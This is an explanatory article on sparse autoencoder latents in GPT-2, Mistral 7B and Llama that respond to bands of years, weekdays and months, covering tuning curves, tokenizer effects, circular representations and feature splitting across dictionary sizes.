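# Sparse Autoencoder Latents That Respond to Ranges of Numbers, Years and Dates

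## What a range-tuned latent is and how its band is measured

A language model splits text into tokens (a word, part of a word, or a few digits), and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. In Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. Single entries rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers who study what a model represents train a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few units, called latents, from a large set called the dictionary. Some latents respond to a topic or a language. Others respond to numbers, and many of those respond only to numbers within a range. For example, a latent might be active on the years from 1940 to 1955 and inactive on all others.

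A range-tuned latent is active on a run of values called its band, and the values at which the band begins and ends are its edges. A plot of the latent's activation against the value is its tuning curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) takes this term from neuroscience, where it describes nerve cells that respond to a restricted range of some quantity. A band that starts at 1940 and stops at 1955 may be evidence that the model treats those years as a period, but an edge can also arise in several ways unrelated to periods, including from the arithmetic of the autoencoder.

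### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into latent activations, and a decoder, which turns them back into a vector. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the result as a sum:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector and c a constant vector. Each d is the decoder direction of one latent, a vector of length one, and each f is that latent's activation, a number that is never negative. The encoder computes the activations by the rule

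fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − c) − bᵢ)

in which ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by zero. Each latent thus has an encoder direction w, which the rule compares with the activation vector by a dot product, and a threshold b. The latent is active if the dot product exceeds the threshold. (Bricken and colleagues add a bias where the formula above subtracts a threshold; the two differ only in sign.)

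The dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation vector has entries. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. With so many directions to choose from, endless different sums rebuild the same vector, and the training loss has to choose among them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give its general form:

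loss = |x − x̂|² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction x̂. In the second, S is either the sum of the latent activations (the L1 penalty) or the number of active latents (L0), and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. A TopK autoencoder enforces sparsity directly by keeping the k largest activations for each token and setting all others to zero. Bhalla and colleagues, working on Llama 3.1 8B, allowed between 64 and 256 active latents out of 32,768 or 65,536. The loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, and has no term for years, decades or periods.

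This is enough to break a continuous quantity into bands. As the year in a sentence changes and the rest stays fixed, the activation vector moves along a curve or surface that researchers call a manifold. (Bhalla and colleagues describe the word as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and leave open whether these meet the strict mathematical definition.) If the curve is a circle of radius one, four latents pointing both ways along the two axes can rebuild every point on it. But a point midway between two axes needs two latents at once, each with activation 0.71, for an L1 penalty of 1.41. A single latent pointing straight at that point would have a penalty of only 1. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the penalty disfavours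 the solution with two active latents, so a dictionary will probably come to hold many latents that lie in the plane of the circle. Each is active on only part of the circle, and together they cover all of it, which is called tiling. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on toy circles, the latents divided them into arcs, but tiling did not appear when the distance from the centre also varied.

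### A hundred years on a circle

Take the years from 1900 to 1999 and place them evenly round a circle of radius one, so that neighbouring years stand 3.6 degrees apart and 1999 comes round next to 1900. The layout is less artificial than it sounds, since Engels and colleagues recovered the years of the twentieth century in circular order from GPT-2, an early open model from OpenAI. Give one latent an encoder direction of length one that points at 1950. Its dot product with the position of any year is the cosine of the angle between them, so the latent's activation is

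ReLU(cos(angle from 1950) − b).

With b = 0.9, the latent is active within 25.8 degrees of 1950, or 7.2 years on either side. Since years are whole numbers, the band is the 15 years from 1943 to 1957. With b = 0.99, the latent is active only within 8.1 degrees, or 2.25 years, so the band is the five years from 1948 to 1952. Covering the whole circle takes at least seven latents with b = 0.9 and at least twenty with b = 0.99.

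The band's edge falls between 1957 and 1958 because of b, a number that training adjusts to lower the loss. On the circle, those two years are exactly as far apart as any other neighbours. The edge indicates b only roughly, because any threshold from 0.877 to 0.904 gives the same 15 years.

The tuning curve in this example is a smooth hump that peaks at 0.1 in 1950 and falls to 0.005 by 1943 and 1957. Because the latent's activation fades gradually, where the band ends depends partly on the threshold used to measure it. Counting any activation above zero gives a band of 15 years, while counting only activations above half the peak gives 11 years, from 1945 to 1955.

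With TopK, a latent's band also depends on the positions of the other latents. Suppose that k is 1 and that ten latents of equal strength are centred ten years apart, at 1904.5, 1914.5 and so on. Each year activates only the nearest latent, so the edges fall midway between centres and the bands are the 1900s, the 1910s, the 1920s and so on. Rotating all ten latents three years around the circle changes the bands to 1903 to 1912, 1913 to 1922 and so on, but leaves the reconstruction error exactly the same, because the years are evenly spaced around the circle. An edge on a round number is therefore weak evidence that the model represents decades, unless edges fall on round numbers more often than expected by chance.

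### Examples in text and sweeps of values

There are two usual ways to find out what a real latent responds to. One is to run the model over a large body of text and list the passages on which the latent is most active. This can reveal uses that nobody would have thought to test, for example that a supposed year latent also responds to page numbers. But it is a poor way to measure a band, because the strongest examples come from the top of the tuning curve. If a text mentions every year equally often, the strongest fifth of the activations of the 15-year latent above all come from 1949, 1950 and 1951, and a reader who sees only those will mistake a broad latent for a narrow one. Real text also mentions some years more often than others, so a common year near the edge can displace a rare one at the peak from the list.

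The list also leaves out every passage on which the latent is inactive. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), distinguish specificity, the probability that a concept is present when the latent is active, from sensitivity, the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present. Inspecting active examples gives information only about specificity. Measuring sensitivity requires a collection of texts in which the concept occurs, whether or not the latent responds, and for vague concepts they needed a language model to rate the texts for relevance. They found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic that no single one covers. Sensitivity to years is easier to measure because a short program can find nearly every four-digit year in a corpus, although it will also pick up some prices and street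 numbers.

The other method is a sweep, which puts each value in turn into the same prompt and records the latent's activation at a fixed token. Bhalla and colleagues ran 199 years through the template "The date is year" and read the activations at the last token. A sweep gives the complete tuning curve, including rare years. In most of their dictionaries, they found latents that are active every ten years because they respond to the last digit of the year. Such a latent has no single band, and a list of its top passages might not reveal the pattern.

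A sweep does not show how the latent behaves on other prompts. A latent that is active on both years and prices will look like a pure year latent if the prompt is about dates. The measured edges may also depend on the prompt's wording. In the circle example, suppose another prompt makes the activation vector 10% longer without changing its direction. The latent with b = 0.9 is then active wherever 1.1 times the cosine exceeds 0.9, so its band widens from 15 years to 19. If the vector is instead 5% shorter, the band shrinks to 11 years. Length does vary in practice. In the circles that Engels and colleagues recovered, the direction of greatest variation was usually an "intensity" that appeared as the radius.

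Averaging a latent's activation on each number over varied prompts would separate the band edges that come from the latent from those that come from one sentence. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used this kind of averaging in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* to test whether GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They generated 10,000 sentences from one template, drew the noun at random from a pool of 120, and averaged the model's predictions over all sentences with the same two-digit start year. Bricken and colleagues similarly require that a latent's description hold on a diverse dataset that includes synthetic examples.

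### How tokenizers cut numbers

Both methods record an activation at a token, but a year can be more than one token. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model receives it, follows different rules in different models, and these rules matter a good deal for numbers.

GPT-2 uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a preset size (Singh and Strouse, 2024). Whether a number gets its own token depends on frequency and chance. *Tokenization counts*, the same paper, gives the example that 710 may have a token in GPT-3's tokenizer while 711 does not. For GPT-2, the blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) finds a token for every integer until 521 and for 916 of the first 10,000, so only about 400 of those above 521 have one. Many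 years have their own tokens because writers mention them often. Hanna and colleagues report that multiples of 100 and the years of the twentieth century are single tokens in GPT-2, whereas less frequent years are split in two. For example, 1732 becomes "17" followed by "32", but 1700 is always one token. They had to exclude the single-token years from their experiment, which left 768 usable years between 1000 and 1899.

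Llama 3 splits numbers more regularly. The splitting pattern in the documentation for PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer* takes digits in groups of at most three, and it attaches a preceding space to words but not to digits. Every number of up to three digits is one token. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) states this for three-digit numbers, and the counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) agree at 9, 10, 99 and 100. Longer numbers split from the left, as the paper *IGC* (2025) confirms for Llama 3.1 8B, so a four-digit year becomes a three-digit token followed by a one-digit token. Mistral 7B gives every digit its own token.

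| Model | 450 | 1732 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 450 | 17 + 32 | 1945 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | 450 | 173 + 2 | 194 + 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 + 5 + 0 | 1 + 7 + 3 + 2 | 1 + 9 + 4 + 5 |

The way a tokenizer splits numbers has large effects on a model's behaviour. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) tested two models on the "greater than" sentences, and GPT-2 small scored 100 per cent while Llama 3 8B scored zero. Llama 3 failed because of its tokenizer, not because it couldn't compare years. The prompts stop after "17" and call for a two-digit token next, a sequence that Llama 3's tokenizer never produces, so the model put its probability on blank space.

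Tokenization can also create the edges of a band. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation vector at the token "194" cannot depend on the digit that follows. Any latent read at that token has the same activation for all ten years from 1940 to 1949, and its edges fall on decades regardless of the shape of the model's manifold. The next token, "5", is the same in 1945 and 1985, so information about the decade has to come from the previous token through the attention layers. In GPT-2, most years before 1900 take two tokens and the years from 1900 on take one. A latent whose band begins at 1900 could therefore be responding to the century or to the change in the number of tokens, and a sweep across that year cannot distinguish the two.

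## 2024: Clusters of latents for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years

When researchers began to train sparse autoencoders on language models, they usually assumed that a model gives each concept a single direction, and that the concept is stronger the further the activation vector extends along it. This is one half of the linear representation hypothesis. The other half is that an activation vector is a sum of a few such directions. Earlier studies had supported the first half by finding single directions for the truth of a statement, for longitude and latitude, and for the years in which people were born and died. On this view, a year is a position along a line, so one latent pointing along the line could represent every year, and there would be no need for a latent that responds only to the 1940s.

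Bricken and colleagues had expected features to repel one another and spread out roughly evenly, but in 2023 they found that the decoder directions of related latents clustered together, and that the clusters grew with the dictionary. With 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, an encoding that writes binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. Of the three, one responded to letters and another to digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this split to the tokenizer, which would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is not followed by another digit.

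Such feature splitting might mean that a larger dictionary picks out finer concepts that the model really has. Bricken and colleagues also speculated, without testing it, that a concept could be a "feature manifold" of more than one dimension. Some manifolds can't be uniquely described by a finite number of directions, so a dictionary could keep splitting its latents as it grew, and there might be no correct number of latents.

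Engels and colleagues at MIT took up the idea in May 2024 and searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B dictionaries for features that need two dimensions. They use "feature" to mean something the model represents, rather than a latent of the dictionary. They dispute that one dimension is always enough, but the circles they found lie in planes and so are still linear in the sense of occupying a linear subspace. They spelled out this distinction after an earlier version of the paper set off a debate about it.

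### A test for features with two dimensions

Two unrelated one-dimensional features can also fill a plane, so a definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude such pairs. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions. Either a and b are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or the feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, one of which needs fewer dimensions. Dog breed is an example of such a mixture, because a poodle is not also a beagle. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

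Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the paper replaces them by two measures of degree:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

The separability index S is the mutual information between two coordinates, or the number of bits that one gives about the other, at the rotation where this number is smallest. On a circle of radius one, a point with an x of 0.6 must have a y of 0.8 or −0.8. No rotation removes this dependence, so S is high. In a round Gaussian cloud, x gives no information about y, so S is zero.

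The mixture index M is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin strip across the plane. The direction v and the constant c determine where the strip lies, and ε determines its width relative to the typical distance of the points from its centre line. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. If half the points lie on each axis, a strip along either axis contains at least half of them.

An irreducible feature should therefore have a high S and a low M. In a test on synthetic data, a feature built to be irreducible had an S of 2.68 bits and an M of 0.18, while one built to be reducible had an S of 0.37 bits and an M of 0.64. No cut-off separates the two classes, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of reducibility may be subjective.

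### From decoder directions to circles

Latents that share a manifold may be scattered among the thousands in a dictionary. To find them, Engels and colleagues build on their sparsity argument. If the sparsity penalty leads a dictionary to learn many latents in the plane of a two-dimensional feature, each of those latents has neighbours that point in nearly the same direction. One can therefore measure the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions), link the pairs above a threshold, and treat each connected group as one candidate feature.

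The links matter more than the overall similarity of the group. Suppose that seven latents, one for each weekday, point at the corners of a regular heptagon. Neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.62, but Monday and Thursday point almost opposite ways, at −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 still puts all seven in one group, because the links run from Monday to Tuesday, from Tuesday to Wednesday and so on round the ring. A threshold of 0.7 cuts every link. (Real weekday latents probably share a common component as well, which would raise all of these similarities.)

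Engels and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial circles. With points spread evenly round one circle, an SAE with two latents had to use both for every point, which gave a sparsity loss of 1.93. Two SAEs with ten latents each, trained from different random starts, had losses of 1.27 and 1.28. Their latents spread out round the circle, and only some were active on each point. They conclude that there is no natural choice of directions for such a circle, so the data do not determine where one latent's band ends and the next begins. They then used data from two circles in perpendicular planes within a ten-dimensional space. Clustering the latents by similarity recovered both circles almost exactly.

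For GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, the researchers used a public dictionary of about 25,000 latents that Joseph Bloom had trained on layer 7. They divided the latents into 1,000 clusters using spectral clustering, an algorithm that splits a network of similarities into a preset number of groups, and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters by eye.

For Mistral 7B, they trained their own dictionaries of 65,536 latents each on layers 8, 16 and 24 of the model's 32, using more than a billion tokens of text. The dictionaries were too large for spectral clustering, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. Layer 8 gave roughly 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents, and they inspected about 2,000 of them.

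They inspected the clusters in the same way for both models. For each cluster, they ran text through the SAE, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and rebuilt the activation vectors from the remaining latents, skipping tokens on which no latent in the cluster was active. This removes other information in the activation vector at "Monday", such as the subject of the sentence. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the rebuilt vectors and plotted the components against each other. The first component was usually an intensity, so the points formed a cone, and the circle was visible in the later components.

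### Three circles in GPT-2, two in Mistral 7B

In GPT-2, three of the clusters gave circles with their values in calendar order, one each for weekdays, months, and years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months, but none for years. On the Mistral circles, tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

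The paper does not explain why Mistral 7B lacks a year circle. The tokenizer is a likely reason. GPT-2 has single tokens for twentieth-century years and Mistral 7B does not, so in GPT-2 one activation vector can represent the whole year from the first layer on. This may also be why the GPT-2 circle covers only that century.

Engels and colleagues plot weekdays and months on the second and third principal components, but years on the third and fourth, so the first two components account for more of the variation in the rebuilt year vectors than the two plotted. Years also don't repeat as weekdays and months do, so a closed circle puts 1999 beside 1900 with no basis in the calendar. The plot may show one turn of a curve that winds through several dimensions, since such a curve can look like a ring on two of them.

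Engels and colleagues picked out the circles by eye, then used the two indices as a check. For each of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, they averaged the indices over four planes (components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5) and ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M). Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They also ranked the clusters by each index separately and took the minimum of the two positions. Weekdays and years stayed near the top, at 8th and 12th, but months fell to 105th.

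A high rank is still weak evidence of a meaningful circle. Eight clusters scored above the weekdays in the first ranking, and Engels and colleagues say they may have failed to interpret some of the high scorers. The weekdays' values were also not close to the ideal. On the plane of their circle, S was 0.95 bits and M was 0.48, between the values for the synthetic examples. Seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon would give an M of only 0.29, because a thin strip can contain at most two of them. The weekdays' higher M probably comes from tokens on which the cluster was only weakly active, which lie near the centre.

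The clusters also depend on the threshold. Engels and colleagues reran the Mistral clustering with thresholds from 0.1 to 1 and with two, three or four neighbours for each latent. In each run they found the cluster that best matched the original weekday cluster, measured by the number of latents in both clusters divided by the number in either. At low thresholds the weekday latents were part of one huge cluster, and at high thresholds they split into single latents. In the range between, which they call reasonably stable, the weekday cluster was recognisable and the number of neighbours made little difference.

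This test of weekdays in Mistral 7B gives no information about the years in GPT-2, where the clustering algorithm takes a number of clusters rather than a threshold. Decoder similarity is also not reliable everywhere, since work on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026 found that it failed to group the latents that belong together.

### Interventions on weekdays and months

A circle in a plot may be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven durations, and a similar set for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2, the only model with a year circle, answered 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, even though it also had circles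 for weekdays and months.

The interventions therefore concern Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In both models, PCA on the activations at the weekday or month token showed a circle at many layers, without any dictionary. Engels and colleagues reduced these activations to five principal components and fitted a linear probe from them to a unit circle on which the weekdays or months are evenly spaced. Then, as the model ran, they moved the point on the circle from, say, Monday to Thursday, and replaced everything in the activations outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. If the model computes its answer from the circle, it should now answer as if the prompt had mentioned Thursday.

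In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the layer's whole activation vector with the one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, and the effect was clearest for weekdays. The effect faded in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. Because the method replaces the rest of the vector with an average, it shows that the circle is enough to steer the answer, but not that the models use only the circle.

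In a further test on Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues put the point at many positions, from the centre of the circle to twice its radius, and found that the answer depended on the angle. If each weekday were a separate one-dimensional feature, there would be no reason to expect angles between two days to have this orderly effect.

These circles came from probes, so Engels and colleagues ran a separate experiment to connect them with the latents. For weekdays in Mistral 7B, they fitted a probe within the plane that the clustering had found at layer 8. They measured each intervention by the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the probe on the clustered plane reached −2.01, and an ordinary probe fitted directly to the task reached −2.58. When they applied the same two probes at layer 6, the ordinary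 probe had no effect (0.03), while the probe on the clustered plane still reached −2.32. The cluster of latents had therefore located a plane that the model uses for weekdays, and had done so more robustly than the ordinary probe.

No comparable test exists for years:

| Evidence in Engels and colleagues | Weekdays | Months | Years 1900–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle rebuilt from a cluster of latents | GPT-2, Mistral 7B | GPT-2, Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
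| Circle in the activations themselves | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | None reported |
| Intervention on a circle found by a probe | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | None reported |
| Intervention on the plane found by clustering | Mistral 7B | None reported | None reported |

The second row matters because each rebuilt vector is a sum of decoder directions, so a plot of these vectors shows how the dictionary arranges the years. The model's own activations might follow a somewhat different curve.

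Weekdays are also an imperfect guide to years because they are few and distinct. Engels and colleagues note that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon and the months at those of a dodecagon, with nothing between neighbours. So a latent that is active only on Mondays has a range that ends in the gaps on either side. Mistral 7B can still place a time between two days. At layer 30, its activations for "very early on" a given day shifted towards the day before, and those for "very late on" that day shifted towards the day after. A hundred evenly spaced years on one circle would have no comparable gaps, so a latent's range could start or end between any two of them.

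### Bands or single years

Engels and colleagues do not list the latents in the year cluster or plot their tuning curves, so it is unclear whether each latent responds to a single year or a band of years. Either could produce the circle. A hundred single-year latents would do so if their decoder directions were arranged in order around a ring. A dozen latents with broad, overlapping bands would too, because a year between the centres of two bands would activate both latents, and its position would shift from one towards the other as their relative activations changed. Bands that do not overlap fit the plot less well, because all the years in a band would lie in the same direction from the centre, and the points would form a few spokes instead of a circle.

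The average cluster size is slight evidence that the year latents are broad. Dividing about 25,000 latents among 1,000 clusters gives an average of 25 per cluster, too few for one latent per year of the twentieth century. But clusters can differ greatly in size, and the paper does not give the size of the year cluster.

Neuronpedia, a website that displays the latents of public dictionaries with labels written by language models, describes latent 1052 in the same GPT-2 dictionary as responding to "years from the 1950s". A second label, written by a different model, gives specific years, particularly in the middle of the twentieth century. The next tokens that this latent promotes most strongly include "Eisenhower", "Truman", "1946" and "1958". The latent seems to respond to a band of years, though the two labels differ on how wide it is. Neuronpedia's labels for another latent in this dictionary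 mention four-digit years in general, with no particular period.

The weekday latents look similarly mixed. Neuronpedia describes one as responding to days of the week, "particularly Thursday". Another was labelled "days of the week" by one model and the word "Monday" by the other. None of these pages states whether the latent belongs to a cluster from the paper. The labels also come from sampled passages, not sweeps.

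Whether a latent covers one weekday or several may depend as much on the dictionary's size as on the model. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* gives a clear example of this *feature splitting*. The smallest dictionary has one latent for all weekdays, while the largest ones have a latent for each day, along with some that cover several.

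## 2024: Year bands in GPT-2 dictionaries of increasing size

Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and Neel Nanda published *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* on the forum LessWrong in August 2024. Prompted by the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues had found, they compared the latents for weekdays, months and years in dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small. As the dictionaries grew, the weekday and month latents split into latents for single days and months, but most year latents still covered several years.

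### Eight dictionaries for one layer

The researchers took the dictionaries from earlier work, and the model, layer and range of sizes match those in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024). The eight dictionaries in that paper reconstruct the activation vector that enters layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and each has twice as many latents as the one before. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that all eight were trained with the same sparsity penalty on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

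| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents per token | Squared error | The average latent is active on one token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 22 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 39 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 140 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 280 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 570 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 1,160 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 2,240 |

The last column is the size of the dictionary divided by the number of active latents. The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about nine more are active on a typical token, so its average latent is active about a hundredth as often. A latent that responded to every year from 1900 to 2020 would be active unusually often in such a dictionary. Splitting it into latents for narrower bands of years is one way to make each one active less often.

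A larger dictionary can split a smaller dictionary's latents into narrower ones or add latents for concepts that the smaller one misses. Bussmann and Leask distinguished these cases by comparing a 1,536-latent dictionary with a 768-latent one. For 657 of the larger dictionary's latents, no decoder direction in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.7. When they added these latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time, the error fell in 628 cases. The other 879 latents had a close counterpart, and adding them one at a time raised the error in 598 cases, because the smaller dictionary already represented much of the same information. Latents that divide a broad year band into narrower ones would probably be among these 879.

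### From one weekday latent to ten

Leask, Bussmann and Nanda prompted GPT-2 with the days of the week and looked for latents that responded strongly. The 768-latent dictionary had one, which was active on all seven days. The 98,304-latent dictionary had ten. Seven were each active on a single day, and three were active on every day.

They then ran PCA on the decoder directions. The smallest dictionary's one weekday latent lies near the mean of all the weekday latents, so it adds roughly the same vector for a Monday as for a Thursday. Information about which day it is must come from other latents or be missing from the reconstruction. The single-day latents form clusters across dictionary sizes, which suggests that the larger dictionaries learn much the same directions. Months followed the same pattern, starting from one general latent.

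A commenter on the post by Bussmann and Leask proposed weekdays as a test of what splitting means. The commenter expected a general weekday latent to split first into three latents that together span the plane of the circle. A larger dictionary would have seven latents that are never active together, and the number would then ideally stay at seven. The largest dictionary has seven single-day latents, along with three general ones. Leask, Bussmann and Nanda did not test for the intermediate three-latent stage.

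They counted a latent as specific to one day if that day was the most active token in each of the latent's 20 strongest examples. This test is lenient because the strongest examples come from the top of the tuning curve, so a latent that responds to a band of several years could be counted as a single-year latent. Such errors make single-year latents look more common than they are.

### Ranges of years and the turns of decades

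Leask, Bussmann and Nanda plotted the years between 1950 and 2020 on which each year latent was active. Most latents were active on ranges of years, and others followed patterns such as the starts and ends of decades. Only the largest dictionaries had more than a few latents for single years.

The description of the decade latents does not specify whether one such latent is active around a single turn of a decade, such as 1978 to 1982, or on a recurring set of years such as 1960, 1970 and 1980, which would give it several short bands. The tokenizer cannot directly cause either pattern, because GPT-2 reads each twentieth-century year as a single token and nothing in the token for 1960 marks it as the start of a decade. If a latent groups 1960 with 1970, the model must have learned something that the two have in common.

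An example from Leask and colleagues suggests how single-year latents could replace latents of this kind in a larger dictionary. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, but a blue square then needs two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, though they add no information. By the same arithmetic, the 70 years from 1950 to 2019 need either 17 latents (seven for the decades and ten for the last digit) with two active per year, or 70 latents with one active. The calendar study did not test whether GPT-2's year latents combine in this way.

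Leask, Bussmann and Nanda also did not tabulate the widths of the bands, so their results don't show how quickly the bands narrow each time the dictionary doubles, or whether the narrow bands of a large dictionary fit inside the broad bands of a smaller one. If they did fit, the larger dictionary would keep the edges of the old bands and add new ones between them. But feature splitting doesn't always work this way. Leask and colleagues found that some latents in the larger of two dictionaries closely resembled several latents in the smaller one, so a new band could extend across an old edge.

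### Why PCA needed the broad latents

PCA on the single-day latents had put the weekdays in order, but PCA on the single-year latents between 1900 and 2020 ordered only a few from the twenty-first century and none from the twentieth. A group of single-year latents from one of the smaller dictionaries sat in the centre of the plot, which indicates that the first two principal components did not capture the differences between them. When the researchers added the multi-year latents and repeated the PCA, the year latents ran counter-clockwise round the plot in calendar order.

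They do not explain why the broad latents made such a difference, but the reason may be geometric. If the decoder directions for the years from 1950 to 2020 lay evenly along half a circle of radius one, they would be about 2.6 degrees apart. The half-circle would be 2 wide and 1 deep, so PCA on all 71 directions would easily find its plane. If the dictionary had single-year latents only for 2008 to 2016, those nine directions would cover 20.6 degrees, an arc 0.36 wide and only 0.016 deep. This arc is almost straight, so the second principal component would follow any other difference between the nine latents larger than 0.016, such as a difference in the events GPT-2 associates with each year.

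The first component would still run along the arc and put the nine years in order, but it would misplace older ones. It would put 1953 at the same point as 2001, because the half-circle bends back. The multi-year latents cover more of the older decades, so including them spreads the set along the whole curve, and PCA can recover the plane in which it bends.

The calendar order appeared on the first two components here, whereas Engels and colleagues had to plot the third and fourth to see their circle of years. This may be partly because the methods differ. The first component of their rebuilt vectors was usually an intensity. Decoder directions have no intensity because they all have the same length, and an analysis of them counts each latent once, however often it is active.

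The order is fairly good evidence, since PCA receives only the vectors and no dates. But the researchers labelled only a random quarter of the latents, to keep the plot legible. Each label gives the latent's three most active tokens, which for a broad latent show little more than the peak of its band. The researchers report no measure of how closely position matches date.

### Specificity and date in polar coordinates

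To read the plot more easily, Leask, Bussmann and Nanda converted it to polar coordinates. If p₁ and p₂ are a latent's positions on the two components, its radius is

r = √(p₁² + p₂²)

and its angle is the direction in which it lies from the centre. The angle increases with the calendar year. The radius seems to correspond to how specific a latent is about time. Latents with the largest radius respond to individual recent years, those in the middle to groups of years, and those with a small radius have no direct connection to calendar years.

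Averaging could explain part of this pattern. The general weekday latent pointed near the mean of the single-day latents, and a latent for a group of years may likewise point near the mean of the latents for those years, which would lie inside the curve. But if a hundred years were evenly spaced around a circle, the mean of ten neighbouring years would still be at 98% of the full radius, and the mean of fifty would be at 64%. A latent for one decade should therefore lie almost as far out as a latent for one year, unless the real curve bends much more sharply than the circle.

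The polar plot also shows that latents cover broader groups of years further back in time. This is most likely because web pages mention recent years far more often, and a latent for 1953 lowers the loss only on text that involves 1953. Another comment under the post by Bussmann and Leask makes the general point that a dictionary of any one size splits some latents too finely while lacking latents for rarer concepts. Anthropic had seen a similar effect with chemical elements, some of which had their own latents only in a larger dictionary.

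However, GPT-2's activations for older years may be closer together. In that case, separate latents for 1953 and 1954 would barely improve the reconstruction, however often the two years appeared. Both explanations predict broad bands for older years, so the polar plot cannot distinguish them. Measuring the distances between GPT-2's activations for neighbouring years would help, as would training a dictionary on text that mentions every year equally often.

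### People and events on the same timeline

The researchers next projected the latents that do not respond to years onto the same two components. They cropped the plot to hide 99.5% of the dictionary's 49,152 latents, leaving about 250. Among those with a small radius, they found a rough historical order. A latent for Saddam Hussein comes before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which come before one for Donald Trump.

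By itself, this example is weak evidence. Four names in random order would match the description one time in twelve. Leask, Bussmann and Nanda labelled a random subset of the latents that they judged a person could assign to a period, and they acknowledge that the labels are cherry-picked to that extent. The order also has errors. Latents for "medieval" and "fascism" lie at about the same date, while one for "knight" lies considerably earlier. The researchers suggest that Google's counts of how often books used each word over time may help to explain such cases. If so, the angle may partly reflect when people wrote a word rather than the period it describes.

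A latent for Trump could have a date component even if the model does not represent him on a timeline. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary instead of on the model's activations. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more general units and explained 55% of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into units for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The sparsity penalty encourages such mixtures because one latent that includes everything usually true of Einstein incurs a smaller penalty than several separate ones. A latent for Trump might likewise include some of what GPT-2 associates with the 2010s, because text about him often concerns those years.

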